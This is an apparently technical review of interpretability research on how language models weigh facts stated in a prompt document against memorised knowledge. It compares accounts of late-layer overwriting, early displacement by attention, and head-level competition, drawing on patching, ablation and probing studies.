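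Another result from the same experiments is harder to reconcile with a strong version of the overwriting account. Qwen3-14B almost never gave the memorised capital when the question had the form shown above. When the same false statement was followed instead by "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it gave the memorised capital 95% of the time. Late FFNs might still produce the memorised answer in the second case, since their input depends on the wording, but they clearly don't override the prompt routinely.

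### Late FFNs in hallucinated answers

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of Llama2-7B-chat that behave differently when the model hallucinates. They defined a hallucination as a statement that the retrieved document contradicts or doesn't support, even though the document is accurate and relevant. Human annotators had marked such statements in the dataset they used, RAGTruth, which covers question answering, news summaries and texts written from structured data.

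For every attention head, Sun, Zang and colleagues took the 10% of document tokens that the head attended to most. They averaged these tokens' final-layer states and computed the cosine similarity with the final-layer state of the token at which the model was writing its answer. A high value, the external context score, means that the text being written resembles what the head attended to. For every FFN, they read the residual stream with the logit lens just before and just after the FFN's contribution:

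`PKS_l = JSD(q(h_(l-1) + a_l) ‖ q(h_l))`

Here `q` turns a hidden state into probabilities for the next token. This quantity is called the parametric knowledge score, but it measures how much the FFN changed the prediction, so an FFN that promoted the document's answer would also score high.

The external context score was higher in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. The gap tended to be larger for copying heads, whose weights pass on the tokens they attend to (correlation 0.41). For FFNs in the later layers, the parametric knowledge score was higher in hallucinated answers. These are all correlations, so they don't show whether late FFNs cause hallucinations. Late FFNs might instead contribute more when the model hasn't settled on an answer for some other reason.

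Another comparison makes the second possibility more plausible. Late FFNs changed the prediction less when the model had already memorised the right answer than when it hallucinated. If the score simply measured the use of memory, we might expect it to be high when the model had a correct memory.

Sun, Zang and colleagues also checked whether hallucinations happen because the heads attend to the wrong text. In 65.2% of the hallucinated cases they tested, GPT-4o judged that the passage receiving the most attention contained information found in a truthful answer to the same question. So the model usually attended to relevant text and lost the information afterwards, as the overwriting account predicts.

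However, they excluded cases with above-average parametric knowledge scores from this test, so the information was disappearing in answers where the FFNs were not unusually active. They suggest that the cause might be copy-suppression heads, attention heads that lower the score of tokens other heads have promoted. If they are right, attention heads do some of the overwriting.

#### Amplifying and removing FFNs

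They then intervened on the model while it processed truthful answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became. In one experiment they replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random noise. In another they multiplied by ten the output of the five late FFNs most strongly associated with hallucination. Both interventions lowered the answers' probability more than the same treatment of nearby heads or FFNs did.

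Both experiments are real interventions with sensible controls, and the first is good evidence that truthful answers depend on copying heads. The second is less informative because it shows that certain FFNs harm truthful answers at ten times their normal output, but not that they do so at their normal output. Sun, Zang and colleagues ran a better test on 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, removing an FFN to see whether the model relied less on memory. The table gives their score for bias towards memorised answers, in percent.

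| FFN removed | HotpotQA | SQuAD | NQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.44 | 5.10 | 4.45 |
| Layer 32 (the last) | 0.52 | 1.24 | 2.55 |
| Layer 16 | −1.61 | 2.18 | 2.16 |
| Layer 1 | 1.33 | 3.30 | no value |

Removing the last FFN reduced the bias on all three datasets, which supports the account. But removing the FFN halfway through the network reduced it more on two of the three. In the layer measurements for Llama2-7B, the answer text has only just begun to matter at layer 16. An FFN there can strengthen a memorised answer, but it doesn't yet have much of a document answer to overwrite. The table also lacks accuracy figures, so some of the reduction might come from general damage to the model, especially at layer 1, where the calculation for NQ failed because it required dividing by zero.

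Later work has treated the mechanism as established. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) uses it to explain the finding that any document in the prompt, even an irrelevant one, often makes models disregard answers they have memorised. The mechanism doesn't fit this finding well, because feed-forward layers that add too much memorised content should make memorised answers more common.

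#### A second study of FFN activity

In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in Llama3-8B-Instruct. They measured the share of an FFN's neurons (its individual units) with a positive activation while the model produced an answer. In a narrow range of middle-to-deep layers, this share was higher for answers they labelled unfaithful.

Huang and colleagues called an answer unfaithful if it conflicted with the document, but they collected each answer by asking the question several times without a document. An unfaithful answer is thus a mistaken memory, and the model may or may not have kept to it after reading the document. The correlation could therefore reflect what FFNs do when a memorised answer is wrong.

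The researchers also switched off the selected FFNs, which made the unfaithful answers less probable. They did not report the same measurement for faithful answers, which might have become less probable too. A more useful comparison comes from models they fine-tuned to rely on documents and tested on questions where the model's memory conflicted with the document.

| FFNs switched off | Answers matching the document | Answers matching memory |
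| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.47% | 7.01% |
| The eight selected | 69.54% | 6.18% |
| Eight in the middle layers | 67.11% | 6.85% |
| Eight in the bottom layers | 62.29% | 7.15% |
| Eight at random | 67.65% | 7.20% |

Only the selected FFNs could be removed without losing answers that matched the document. But removing them lowered the share of memorised answers by less than one percentage point and barely changed the share that matched the document. If these FFNs had been overwriting many document answers, removing them should have restored many more of those answers.

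### Entropy neurons and copying

Work on individual neurons in the last layer shows more precisely one way that an FFN can affect copying. Each neuron adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a small group called entropy neurons, whose output vectors point in directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero.

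An entropy neuron hardly changes any token's score directly, but it makes the hidden state longer. The model rescales the final state to a standard size, so the added length shrinks everything else in the state, including the parts that separate one token from another. If two answers have logits of 4 and 2, a softmax over the pair gives the first 88%. If an entropy neuron halves all logits, they become 2 and 1, and the first answer gets 73%. The distribution is flatter, so its entropy is higher, but the order of the answers is the same.

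Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons lower a model's confidence when induction heads are continuing a repeated sequence. They interpret this as a hedge against confident mistakes. This raised the possibility that the neurons restrain copying from the prompt and so favour memorised facts.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested this on five models with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can continue with the prompt's answer (Italy), its memorised answer (France) or neither. Tighidet and colleagues selected a handful of entropy neurons in each model's final layer, 12 of 8,192 in Phi-1.5. They fixed each neuron's activation at its average over the dataset, and repeated this with 100 random sets of other neurons as a control.

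The table's second column gives the share of all prompts on which the source of the answer changed. The last two columns give the shares of "neither" answers and of memorised answers that changed to answers copied from the prompt, with the average for random neurons in brackets.

| Model | Source changed | Neither → prompt | Memory → prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
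| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Because this intervention has a control, it supports the causal claim that entropy neurons hold back some copying in all five models. Ablating them turned more of either the "neither" answers or the memorised answers into copies than ablating random neurons did. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that the neurons play a significant role in the choice between the prompt and memory. The effect is larger than for most random sets, but it is tiny, affecting at most 1% of prompts.

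The mechanism should produce only a small effect, because Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's top-ranked token, and shrinking all the logits equally cannot change which token that is. Any change must come from the neurons' slight direct effect on individual logits. The result also depends on the replacement value. When they fixed Llama-3-8B's entropy neurons at three standard deviations above their average instead, the source changed on 99.5% of prompts, though such an extreme value may disrupt the model in other ways.

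Most of the new copies came from prompts on which the model had given neither the memorised answer nor the one in the prompt. In GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-3, ablating the entropy neurons turned fewer memorised answers into copies than ablating random neurons did. Only Mistral-7B showed a clear shift from memory to the prompt, and it affected about one memorised answer in 45.

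## The case that a document holding the answer displaces memory

One account is that a model with the answer in its prompt mostly copies it and barely uses its stored facts. An attention head at the last position can find the answer in the prompt and copy it in one step, while recalling a stored fact takes many layers. This account differs from the overwriting account, in which memorised content arrives in the late layers and overrides the document's answer, because it implies that little memorised content arrives at all.

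That would be a problem for the claim about late layers, because the final layers can't restore the influence of a fact that the earlier layers never retrieved, unless they retrieve it themselves.

### Causal tracing in Llama 2 and Phi-2

The evidence for this view began with small models. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) studied two models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and had GPT-4 write a short document for each. Every document contained the correct answer exactly once, near the start.

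Their main method was causal tracing, a form of patching. The researcher corrupts some of the words, so that the model loses the answer, then restores the output of one component from a normal run. The indirect effect of that component, `h`, is the resulting gain in the answer's probability:

`IE(h) = P_restored(answer) − P_corrupted(answer)`

Wadhwa and colleagues measured the average FFN effect at the last token of the subject, where recall normally starts. In Llama 2, it was 0.2 without a document and 0.0375 with one. They traced only 50 prompts, because tracing with a document took hours. A follow-up paper, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), reports a larger fall over the full set of prompts, about tenfold in Llama 2 and 35-fold in Phi-2.

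The comparison is imperfect because the researchers corrupted more text when a document was present. Without a document, they corrupted only the subject, so restoring one FFN output could repair much of the damage. With a document, they corrupted the document too, and about 100 corrupted words remained after the restoration. Some of the fall may come from this extra damage rather than from a change in how the model uses memory.

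Attention knockouts avoid this problem because they leave the words intact. When the prompt included a document, blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the question lowered the answer's probability by less than 5%. Blocking attention to the answer in the document lowered it by up to 20% in Llama 2 and 25% in Phi-2. Ghosh and colleagues give the same 20% and 25% for a different intervention, blocking attention to the subject when there is no document. Both results could be right, but one of the papers may contain a labelling error.

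Wadhwa and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the last position ignores the subject in the question and relies solely on the document. They also measured how much attention transfers to the last position from each source, averaging the largest 5% of contributions. In Llama 2 with a document, the answer token scored 7.1 and the subject 5.6, so the subject still contributed. In the knockouts, blocking the answer token lowered the answer's probability by at most a quarter. The rest of that probability must depend on information that reaches the last position by some other route, possibly from memory.

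The documents also agreed with what the models had memorised. A model that used both sources would still answer correctly after losing one, so the models may have been using their memory even though blocking the subject had little effect.

### Copying in Atlas

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, used documents that contradict memory. They studied Atlas, a 2022 model from Meta in which an encoder reads the question and the document and a decoder writes the answer. They kept only questions that Atlas could answer without a document, then replaced the true answer in the document with a substitute of the same kind. Their measure of copying was:

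`Y = log [P(substitute) / P(true answer)]`

The table shows how Atlas answered "What is the capital of Sweden?" with different sentences as the document.

| Document | Answer | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden. | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634. | Milan | 0.98 |
| Milan has been the capital since 1634. | Stockholm | 0.51 |
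| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Italy. | Stockholm | 0.64 |

Atlas copied "Milan" when the sentence mentioned Sweden and otherwise answered from memory. This check is crude, because the second sentence produced the most confident wrong answer without saying that Milan is a capital.

To find out where copying happens, Farahani and Johansson ran Atlas on the original document but inserted one internal state at a time from the run with the altered document. Only states at the substitute's tokens changed `Y` much. In another experiment, they added noise to the document's words for the subject or the relation, and found that early layers mattered most at the subject and relation tokens and later layers at the answer tokens. They infer that Atlas first evaluates whether the document is relevant and then copies from it. The pattern was similar with documents that Atlas's own retriever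 found, although the researchers kept only those with a single mention of the subject and a single possible answer.

The middle-layer FFNs contributed more to copying than the attention blocks did, probably by converting the copied answer into a form the decoder can use. This is a reason for caution about the overwriting account, which tends to rely on FFN activity as a sign of memory.

Atlas may be a special case because Meta trained it together with a retriever, which could have taught it to copy from retrieved documents. Farahani and Johansson acknowledge that ordinary language models might behave differently.

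Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, therefore turned to three newer models of one or two billion parameters that had no such training. They averaged the hidden states for irrelevant and for relevant documents and used the difference as a steering vector. Adding this vector to a hidden state should push the model towards memory, and subtracting it should push it towards copying. Subtracting three times the vector was enough to induce copying, whether at the subject, at the answer in the document or at the last prompt token. Restoring recall required adding thirty times the vector and worked only at the answer's tokens in the document. In Gemma2-2B, adding it there in an early layer brought back the memorised answer on up to 66% of PopQA questions.

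Adding the vector at the last prompt token reduced copying but did not bring back the memorised answer. Farahani and colleagues conclude that the model has already accepted the document by that point. But their prompt told the models to copy the answer from the document whenever it appeared there, which may explain part of the asymmetry.

### How a document can switch off recall

The best evidence that displacement happens early comes from models that accept both text and images. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave seven such models a short text containing a false statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo", then asked about the same entity, either naming it or showing a picture of it. They kept only cases in which the model recognised the picture and knew the true fact.

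The table gives the percentage of memorised answers for three types of question, first with the entity's name and then with its picture.

| Model | Person's occupation | Building's country | Artwork's artist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7 → 24.6 | 2.2 → 83.0 | 5.6 → 37.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.6 → 13.2 | 3.6 → 2.9 | 13.1 → 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.6 → 60.7 | 21.8 → 34.8 | 4.0 → 52.2 |
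| Ministral-3-8B | 48.9 → 77.2 | 88.8 → 98.9 | 25.9 → 74.5 |

Displacement is far from universal, even with short prompts. With names, Gemma-3-12B behaves as the displacement account predicts, giving the memorised answer at most 9.7% of the time on any of the eight question types. But Ministral-3-8B still gives the memorised country for 88.8% of buildings, even though the text states a different one.

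Pictures produced more memorised answers than names in most cases. To explain the difference, Paraselli and colleagues examined the smallest model of each family on these three question types. They measured its preference as:

`M = log P(memorised answer) − log P(document's answer)`

They first removed the FFN outputs at the entity's tokens, five consecutive layers at a time. This moved `M` strongly towards the document's answer when the entity appeared as a picture, but made much less difference when it appeared by name. The effect with pictures came mostly from removing early FFNs in Gemma and Qwen and those around layers 9 to 14 in Ministral. The FFNs that normally supply the memorised fact therefore contributed little when the entity appeared by name and the document contradicted the fact.

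One possible reason is that these FFNs never contribute much for names, so any document could easily override them. Another is that they contribute a lot by default, but less when the entity's tokens have attended to a conflicting document.

To decide between these explanations, the researchers stopped the entity's tokens from attending to the document, from the first layer up to a chosen cutoff. All other attention stayed intact, so the last position could still read the document's answer directly. With names, `M` still shifted sharply towards memory. The researchers then repeated the masking but replaced the FFN outputs at the entity's tokens with those from the unmasked run, which removed most of the shift.

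This control shows that the FFNs produce the memorised fact when the entity's tokens can't attend to the document, and largely stop producing it when they can. If masking had only deprived the model of the document's answer, restoring the FFN outputs would have made little difference. Attention to the document changes the FFNs' input and so largely prevents recall. This happens at the entity's tokens in the early and middle layers, so the last position has much less memorised content to collect in the late layers.

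With pictures, the same masking had only a small effect. Paraselli and colleagues think the model takes too many layers to recognise the Eiffel Tower in a picture, so the early FFNs have already run before it can connect the picture with the text. To test this, they took the picture's hidden states from a late layer of a run without the false statement and inserted them at the first layer. The share of memorised answers fell to near the level for names, though less completely in Ministral. Replacing the entity's name in the false statement with a picture also made memorised answers more common for questions that used the name. Recall seems to switch off only if the model can match the entity in the question to the entity in the document early enough.

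The mechanism doesn't cover every kind of fact. When the researchers repeated the FFN removal for birth years, the models didn't shift towards the document with either names or pictures. Since these FFNs weren't promoting the memorised year, something else must explain why the models usually gave the document's year.

Whether a document can switch off recall at the question's subject also depends on the order of the prompt. Paraselli and colleagues always put the text before the entity. In a decoder-only model, if the question comes first, its subject tokens can't attend to the document that follows. Yet Farahani and colleagues found that their models almost always copied false answers from the document when the question came first. Switching off recall at the subject therefore can't be the only reason that models follow documents over memory.

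### Near-ceiling copying in large models

Tests that examine only a model's answers suggest that copying is also common in much larger models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (May 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on 450 PopQA questions, each paired with a one-sentence document that gave a false answer. Four models repeated the false answer 94% to 100% of the time, whether the subject was obscure or famous. Llama 4 Maverick did so for 94.7% of obscure subjects but only 72.0% of famous ones.

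These figures somewhat exaggerate how often a document displaced a correct memory, because without documents the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. The results for famous subjects are better evidence, since the models are more likely to have memorised those facts.

A document displaces memory by default in these models, but they still have access to that memory, and the rest of the prompt can prevent the displacement. When an instruction told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer only 6.1% of the time, though DeepSeek V3 still did so 70.8% of the time. In another test, where the models first answered without a document and saw the false statement in a later turn, GPT-5.5's rate of adopting it fell from 98.4% to 84.0%.

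### Document information in the upper layers

If late layers reduced the document's influence, information about the document might become harder to read from their hidden states. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, using the chat versions of Llama 2. For each of 50 well-known facts, ChatGPT wrote 100 passages supporting the truth and 100 supporting a falsehood. The researchers then trained linear probes to tell from the hidden states which version the model had read.

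Probe accuracy was often too close to perfect to distinguish the layers, so they used a measure called usable information:

`I(R → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)`

Here `Y` is the version in the passage and `R` is the hidden state. `H(Y)` is the probe's uncertainty about `Y` without access to `R`, and `H(Y | R)` is its uncertainty with access. The difference is in bits.

Usable information at the last token of the question generally rose with depth. In the 7B and 13B models it stayed high through the final layer, which fits the displacement account better than the late-layer claim. In the 70B model it rose more slowly and fell slightly in the last few layers.

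A further experiment makes this late fall hard to attribute to memory. Ju and colleagues invented four passwords for "the president's laptop", so the 70B model had no memorised answer, and gave it passages that stated one of them. A hidden state can carry at most 2 bits about which of the four passwords the passage gave. The average was 1.87 bits in layers 50 to 54 but only 0.95 in layers 75 to 79, yet the model gave the right password almost every time. Late layers can therefore make a document's content harder to read from the hidden state without shifting towards memory or making the answer wrong.

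### Disagreement with the late-layer claim

The two accounts conflict most directly over easy questions with relevant documents. Yeh and Li's confirmation reading requires the model to draw on its memory as well as the document, whereas on the displacement account it makes little use of its memory. The model gives the same answer either way, so researchers can't tell from these cases which account is right unless they also intervene on the model.

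False documents are a better test of the two accounts, because the memorised answer should often win if the final layers favour memory, but should rarely appear if the document displaces it. Both groups studied Gemma-3-27B. Yeh and Li found a clear return towards memory in its late layers. Paraselli and colleagues found that it gave memorised answers to at most 13.1% of questions of any type when the entity appeared by name, and that attention to the document switched off recall for both names and pictures. Any late pull towards memory in this model is therefore usually too weak to change the answer when a short document contradicts the memorised one.

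Memory could still have a weaker influence in the late layers. Paraselli and colleagues intervened only at the entity's tokens, so late FFNs at the last prompt token might add memorised content. In the masking experiment, the shift towards the memorised answer often peaked when the mask reached the middle layers, then shrank a little as it covered later ones. This suggests that late attention to the document sometimes supports the memorised answer, perhaps because the document's mention of the entity has gathered stored facts by then.

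The accounts may also apply to different kinds of documents. Most of the displacement tests used a few sentences that stated the answer plainly, while Yeh and Li used longer retrieved passages, which could count as relevant without stating the answer. When a passage doesn't state the answer, the model has to supply the missing step, often from memory, so its stored facts should stay active.

How often a model copies from a one-sentence prompt is a poor guide to how often it would use the same sentence in a longer document. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a one-sentence false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it, all 31 models gave the document's answer more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. When they instead kept the single sentence and put 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between it and the question, the effect ranged widely,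 from a rise of 64 points in one Pythia model to a fall of 39 in a Ministral model.

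## The case that both sources persist and attention heads settle between them

If a few lines about plant cells can move a model's answers by tens of percentage points in either direction, the model probably still had access to both answers. A third account builds on this observation. It holds that both answers stay in the residual stream and that a small number of attention heads in the middle and late layers determine which one the model gives. On this account, there is no layer at which the model switches from the document to memory, so the late layers may favour memory on one prompt and the document on another.

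### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for single heads that favour one source. They paired 248 countries and territories with false capitals, which gave 62,992 prompts of the kind that Fouilhé and colleagues later reused: "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Every head adds a vector `o_(l,m)` to the residual stream, so its direct effect on the choice is a dot product:

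`D_(l,m) = o_(l,m) · (w_London − w_Warsaw)`

A positive value means that head `m` in layer `l` favours the document's answer, and a negative value means that it favours the memorised one. Yu and colleagues called the first kind in-context heads (now usually context heads) and the second kind memory heads. In each of three models, they picked the head of each kind that changed the most answers when they rescaled its output.

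Pythia-1.4B normally gave the document's answer on 26% of the prompts and the memorised one on 43%. When Yu and colleagues multiplied the output of its memory head by −0.7, these shares became 86.2% and 4%, so changing one head out of 384 can change most of the answers. But a negative factor reverses the head instead of silencing it, so that it suppresses the memorised answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the head matters at its normal strength. Strengthening the head had less effect, raising the share of memorised answers only to 50%.

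The memory head's weights mostly promote geographical words. The same rescaling failed on CounterFact, a dataset of mixed facts, where it made both kinds of answer rarer. The head seems to specialise in geography rather than memorised facts generally.

The positions of these heads also bear on the late-layer claim. The table uses the paper's numbering, which starts at zero.

| Model | Layers in total | Memory head in layer | Context head in layer |
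| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 15 | 19 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 35 | 25 |

The three pairs of heads give no sign of a fixed sequence, such as using the document first and memory afterwards. The memory head comes after the document head in GPT-2 XL but before it in Pythia-1.4B. Three pairs are a small sample, though, and other heads also contribute.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced the same kind of conflict through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using only capital cities the models knew. Zeroing FFN outputs had a large effect in the early layers and little or none in the late ones. The last position instead depended on attention in the middle and late layers. This fits poorly with the overwriting account, at least in these older models.

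They then blocked the last position from attending to one part of the prompt at a time. Information from the question reached the last position first, followed by the candidate answers. When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the memorised answer more likely, as expected. But blocking attention to the country's name in the document made that answer less likely. The last position was apparently extracting a memorised fact from that mention of the country, so a head that attends to the document may be retrieving a memorised fact.

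Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL two statements, one naming a country's true capital and the other a false one. The model chose the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it copied this answer from the true statement and no longer extracted it from the country's name. This supports the displacement account's view that copying replaces recall when the document holds the right answer. Memory may still have influenced which statement the model copied, but so could the order of the statements, because the prompt template put the true one first.

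Jin and colleagues scored each head's causal effect by replacing its output with its output from a prompt that lacked the relevant information, while holding all other heads fixed. To favour one source, they then zeroed the heads that most hindered answers from it. The table gives the results for questions about capitals.

| Model | Memorised answers, unchanged model | Memorised answers, context heads removed | Document's answers, unchanged model | Document's answers, memory heads removed |
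| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% | 97.9% | 40.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% | 93.3% | 62.5% | 99.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 46.3% | 98.1% | 53.7% | 97.4% |

Removing heads is better evidence than rescaling them because removal only takes away what a head was contributing. It can also shift answers towards either source. In Llama2-7B, removing one set of heads makes nearly every answer a memorised one, and removing the other set makes nearly every answer the document's. Both sources must therefore still have been recoverable when these heads acted. In some models, removing the same heads had less effect on questions about other relations. For questions about continents, removing GPT-2 XL's context heads raised its share of memorised answers only from 41.5% to 53.1%.

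### Heads that change role

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that many heads don't have the permanent job that the names "memory head" and "context head" suggest. They asked a small Gemma model about capitals with either no document, a one-sentence false statement, or a persuasive passage supporting the false answer.

Removing almost any attention block or FFN made the memorised answer less likely without a document and more likely with the passage. Part of this is probably an artifact of the starting probabilities. Without a document, the memorised answer is already very likely, so damage to the model can mostly just lower its probability. With the passage, that probability starts near zero, so damage can mostly just raise it.

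The results for single heads are harder to dismiss. The table shows how removing each of four influential heads changed the probability of the document's answer.

| Head (layer, number) | With a one-sentence statement | With a persuasive passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

With a one-sentence statement, all four heads were holding the document's answer back. With the passage, two of them were supporting it. (Li and colleagues call the four "context heads", but by the definition that Jin and colleagues use, a head whose removal helps the document's answer is a memory head. The reversal is the same under either name.)

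Interventions on several heads can also work against each other. With the persuasive passage, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most useful head raised it to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24. Removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14, probably because removing early heads changes what later ones do.

Li and colleagues show how this can happen in a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. The model has to learn two tasks: recalling the fact that belongs to a subject, and copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. The head in the second layer can do both. It gives the word after the trigger an attention score of `C_1` and copies it with strength `C_3`. It gives the subject a score of `C_2` and produces the stored fact with strength `C_4`. If a prompt contains both a subject and a trigger word, the softmax makes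 each attention weight proportional to the exponential of its score, and the model gives the memorised answer if:

`exp(C_2) · C_4 > exp(C_1) · C_3`

Suppose `C_1` is 2, `C_2` is 1, `C_3` is 1 and `C_4` is 2. The copied word then beats the memorised answer by 7.4 to 5.4. If the subject's attention score rises from 1 to 1.5, the memorised answer wins by 9.0 to 7.4. The same head in the same layer produces both outcomes, and the losing answer isn't deleted in either case.

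The model also explains how the same head can switch between copying from the context and recalling facts. The first layer's head marks which word came after the trigger. Without that mark, the second head can't find the word to copy and only recalls facts. Someone who classified the second head as a context head and then removed both heads would therefore also remove the memory. Li and colleagues prove that training can produce such a dual-purpose head, though only under strong simplifications, including a linear form of attention.

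The paper's practical method, JuICE, runs the model twice to avoid these side effects. It records the outputs of a few selected heads in an ordinary run, then adds copies of them, scaled by positive or negative factors, in a second run. With persuasive passages, Gemma gave the true answer 0.2% of the time, averaged over six kinds of fact. JuICE raised this to 73.4%, close to the 78.1% that Gemma reached without any document. For Llama2-7B, JuICE raised the figure from 0.2% to 83.0%.

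So a model can follow the document almost every time while retaining nearly all the facts it would need to answer from memory. This doesn't settle whether the memorised answer was present at the last position in the ordinary run, because subtracting the outputs of context heads could also allow later layers to recall a fact they would not otherwise have retrieved.

### Tracing one entity through the layers

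To find out whether both answers are present, researchers need to look for particular names in the hidden states. An ordinary linear probe is poorly suited to this because its labels are fixed in training, so a probe trained to distinguish Paris from Lyon doesn't help with a prompt about Warsaw and London.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, built a probe that accepts any entity. Special tokens mark the name they want to look for, and a small trained addition to the model's weights, called a LoRA update, processes these markers. The update leaves a weight matrix `W` as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

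`W' = W + BA`

They used rank 8, so `B` has eight columns and `A` has eight rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is about 66,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. They first checked in an attribution experiment that the probe could detect information about freely chosen entities, then followed competing entities from layer to layer.

Probing work reports that traces of conflicting knowledge remain across the layers. This is the most direct support for the third account because it concerns the competing answers themselves rather than the overall similarity of two hidden states. However, a probe with a trained update is more flexible than a linear classifier, so it may extract information that the model's own later layers couldn't use.

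They also found that different sets of attention heads carry the two kinds of knowledge between tokens. Within a head, the softmax means that more attention to one token leaves less for the others. If separate heads handle the document and memory, two passages can take attention from each other, but the document doesn't take any from memory. The two sources then combine only when the heads' outputs are added to the residual stream.

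This conflicts with the dual-purpose head that Li and colleagues describe, in which the document and memory share one softmax and compete directly. Both groups may be partly right, since a model can have specialised heads alongside dual-purpose ones. If the heads are separate, researchers could intervene to turn down memory and leave the document's contribution alone, whereas turning down a dual-purpose head weakens both.

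If the two sources don't share a fixed amount of attention, both can be strong in the hidden state at once, so a single scale from "document" to "memory" describes it poorly. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) therefore represents their interaction in two dimensions.

Zhao and colleagues found that when the sources agree, their contributions gradually accumulate, and the size of the accumulation determines how much they influence the output. On easy questions with relevant documents, then, the document and memory may each add to the score of the same answer, without either having to confirm or replace the other. If so, the model should be more confident with the document than without it. In Yeh and Li's tests, this held for TriviaQA and StrategyQA but mostly failed for NQ and PopQA, so simple addition can't be the whole explanation either.

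Repeated claims within a prompt could also accumulate. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false capital twice instead of once, every Pythia model chose it on 85% to 97% of prompts.

### How wording reverses the outcome

Fouilhé and colleagues' logit-lens readings showed a decisive gap between the two answers only in the second half of the network. They took readings with and without unrelated text before the question, and with the false statement either unchanged or negated ("is not London").

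At the last layer, the gap is the model's preference for the first token of its answer. If the early layers selected one source, the gap should open early too. A gap that opens late and can favour either answer fits the view that heads in the second half of the network weigh two answers that are both still available. But a small gap in the early layers may mean only that the logit lens can't decode the answers there.

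The effect of wording is more informative, because it changes the outcome while the false statement and the model's weights stay the same. Fouilhé and colleagues tried five ways of asking for the capital. The share of memorised answers varied most in Qwen3-14B, by 95 percentage points between the question-and-answer form and the "Of course" form. Qwen3-32B came close, going from 2.1% to 95.2%. The largest difference between wordings was 89.8 points in Pythia-12B and 82.4 in one of the Ministral models. Only the GPT-2 models were fairly stable, with differences of 7 to 16 points.

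A fixed tendency of the last layers to restore memory can't explain these reversals, though overwriting still could if the wording changes how strongly late FFNs respond. Simple copying also explains them poorly, because an induction head should copy the false capital most reliably when the prompt repeats the exact words that preceded it. Yet when the prompt continued with just "The capital of Poland is", Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer 71.0% of the time, far more often than with the question-and-answer form.

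The position of the false statement had a similarly odd effect in Pythia-2.8B. The model chose the document's answer 92.5% of the time when 128 tokens of unrelated text separated the statement from the question, but only 40.7% of the time when the same text came first and the statement directly preceded the question.

### What sets the balance

An account in which heads weigh two answers must explain what sets the weights, or it could fit any result. One candidate is how well the model knows the subject. Kim, Kim and colleagues report in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* that models rely more on memory for facts they hold with high confidence and more on the document for less familiar ones.

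Yu and colleagues counted how often names appeared in Pythia's training data. The more often a country appeared, the more often Pythia and GPT-2 gave its memorised capital. This relationship disappeared when they reversed Pythia-1.4B's memory head, which suggests that familiarity affects the answer largely through that head or others that depend on it. But Fouilhé and colleagues found the pattern clearly in only 17 of their 31 models, and not at all in Qwen3-32B.

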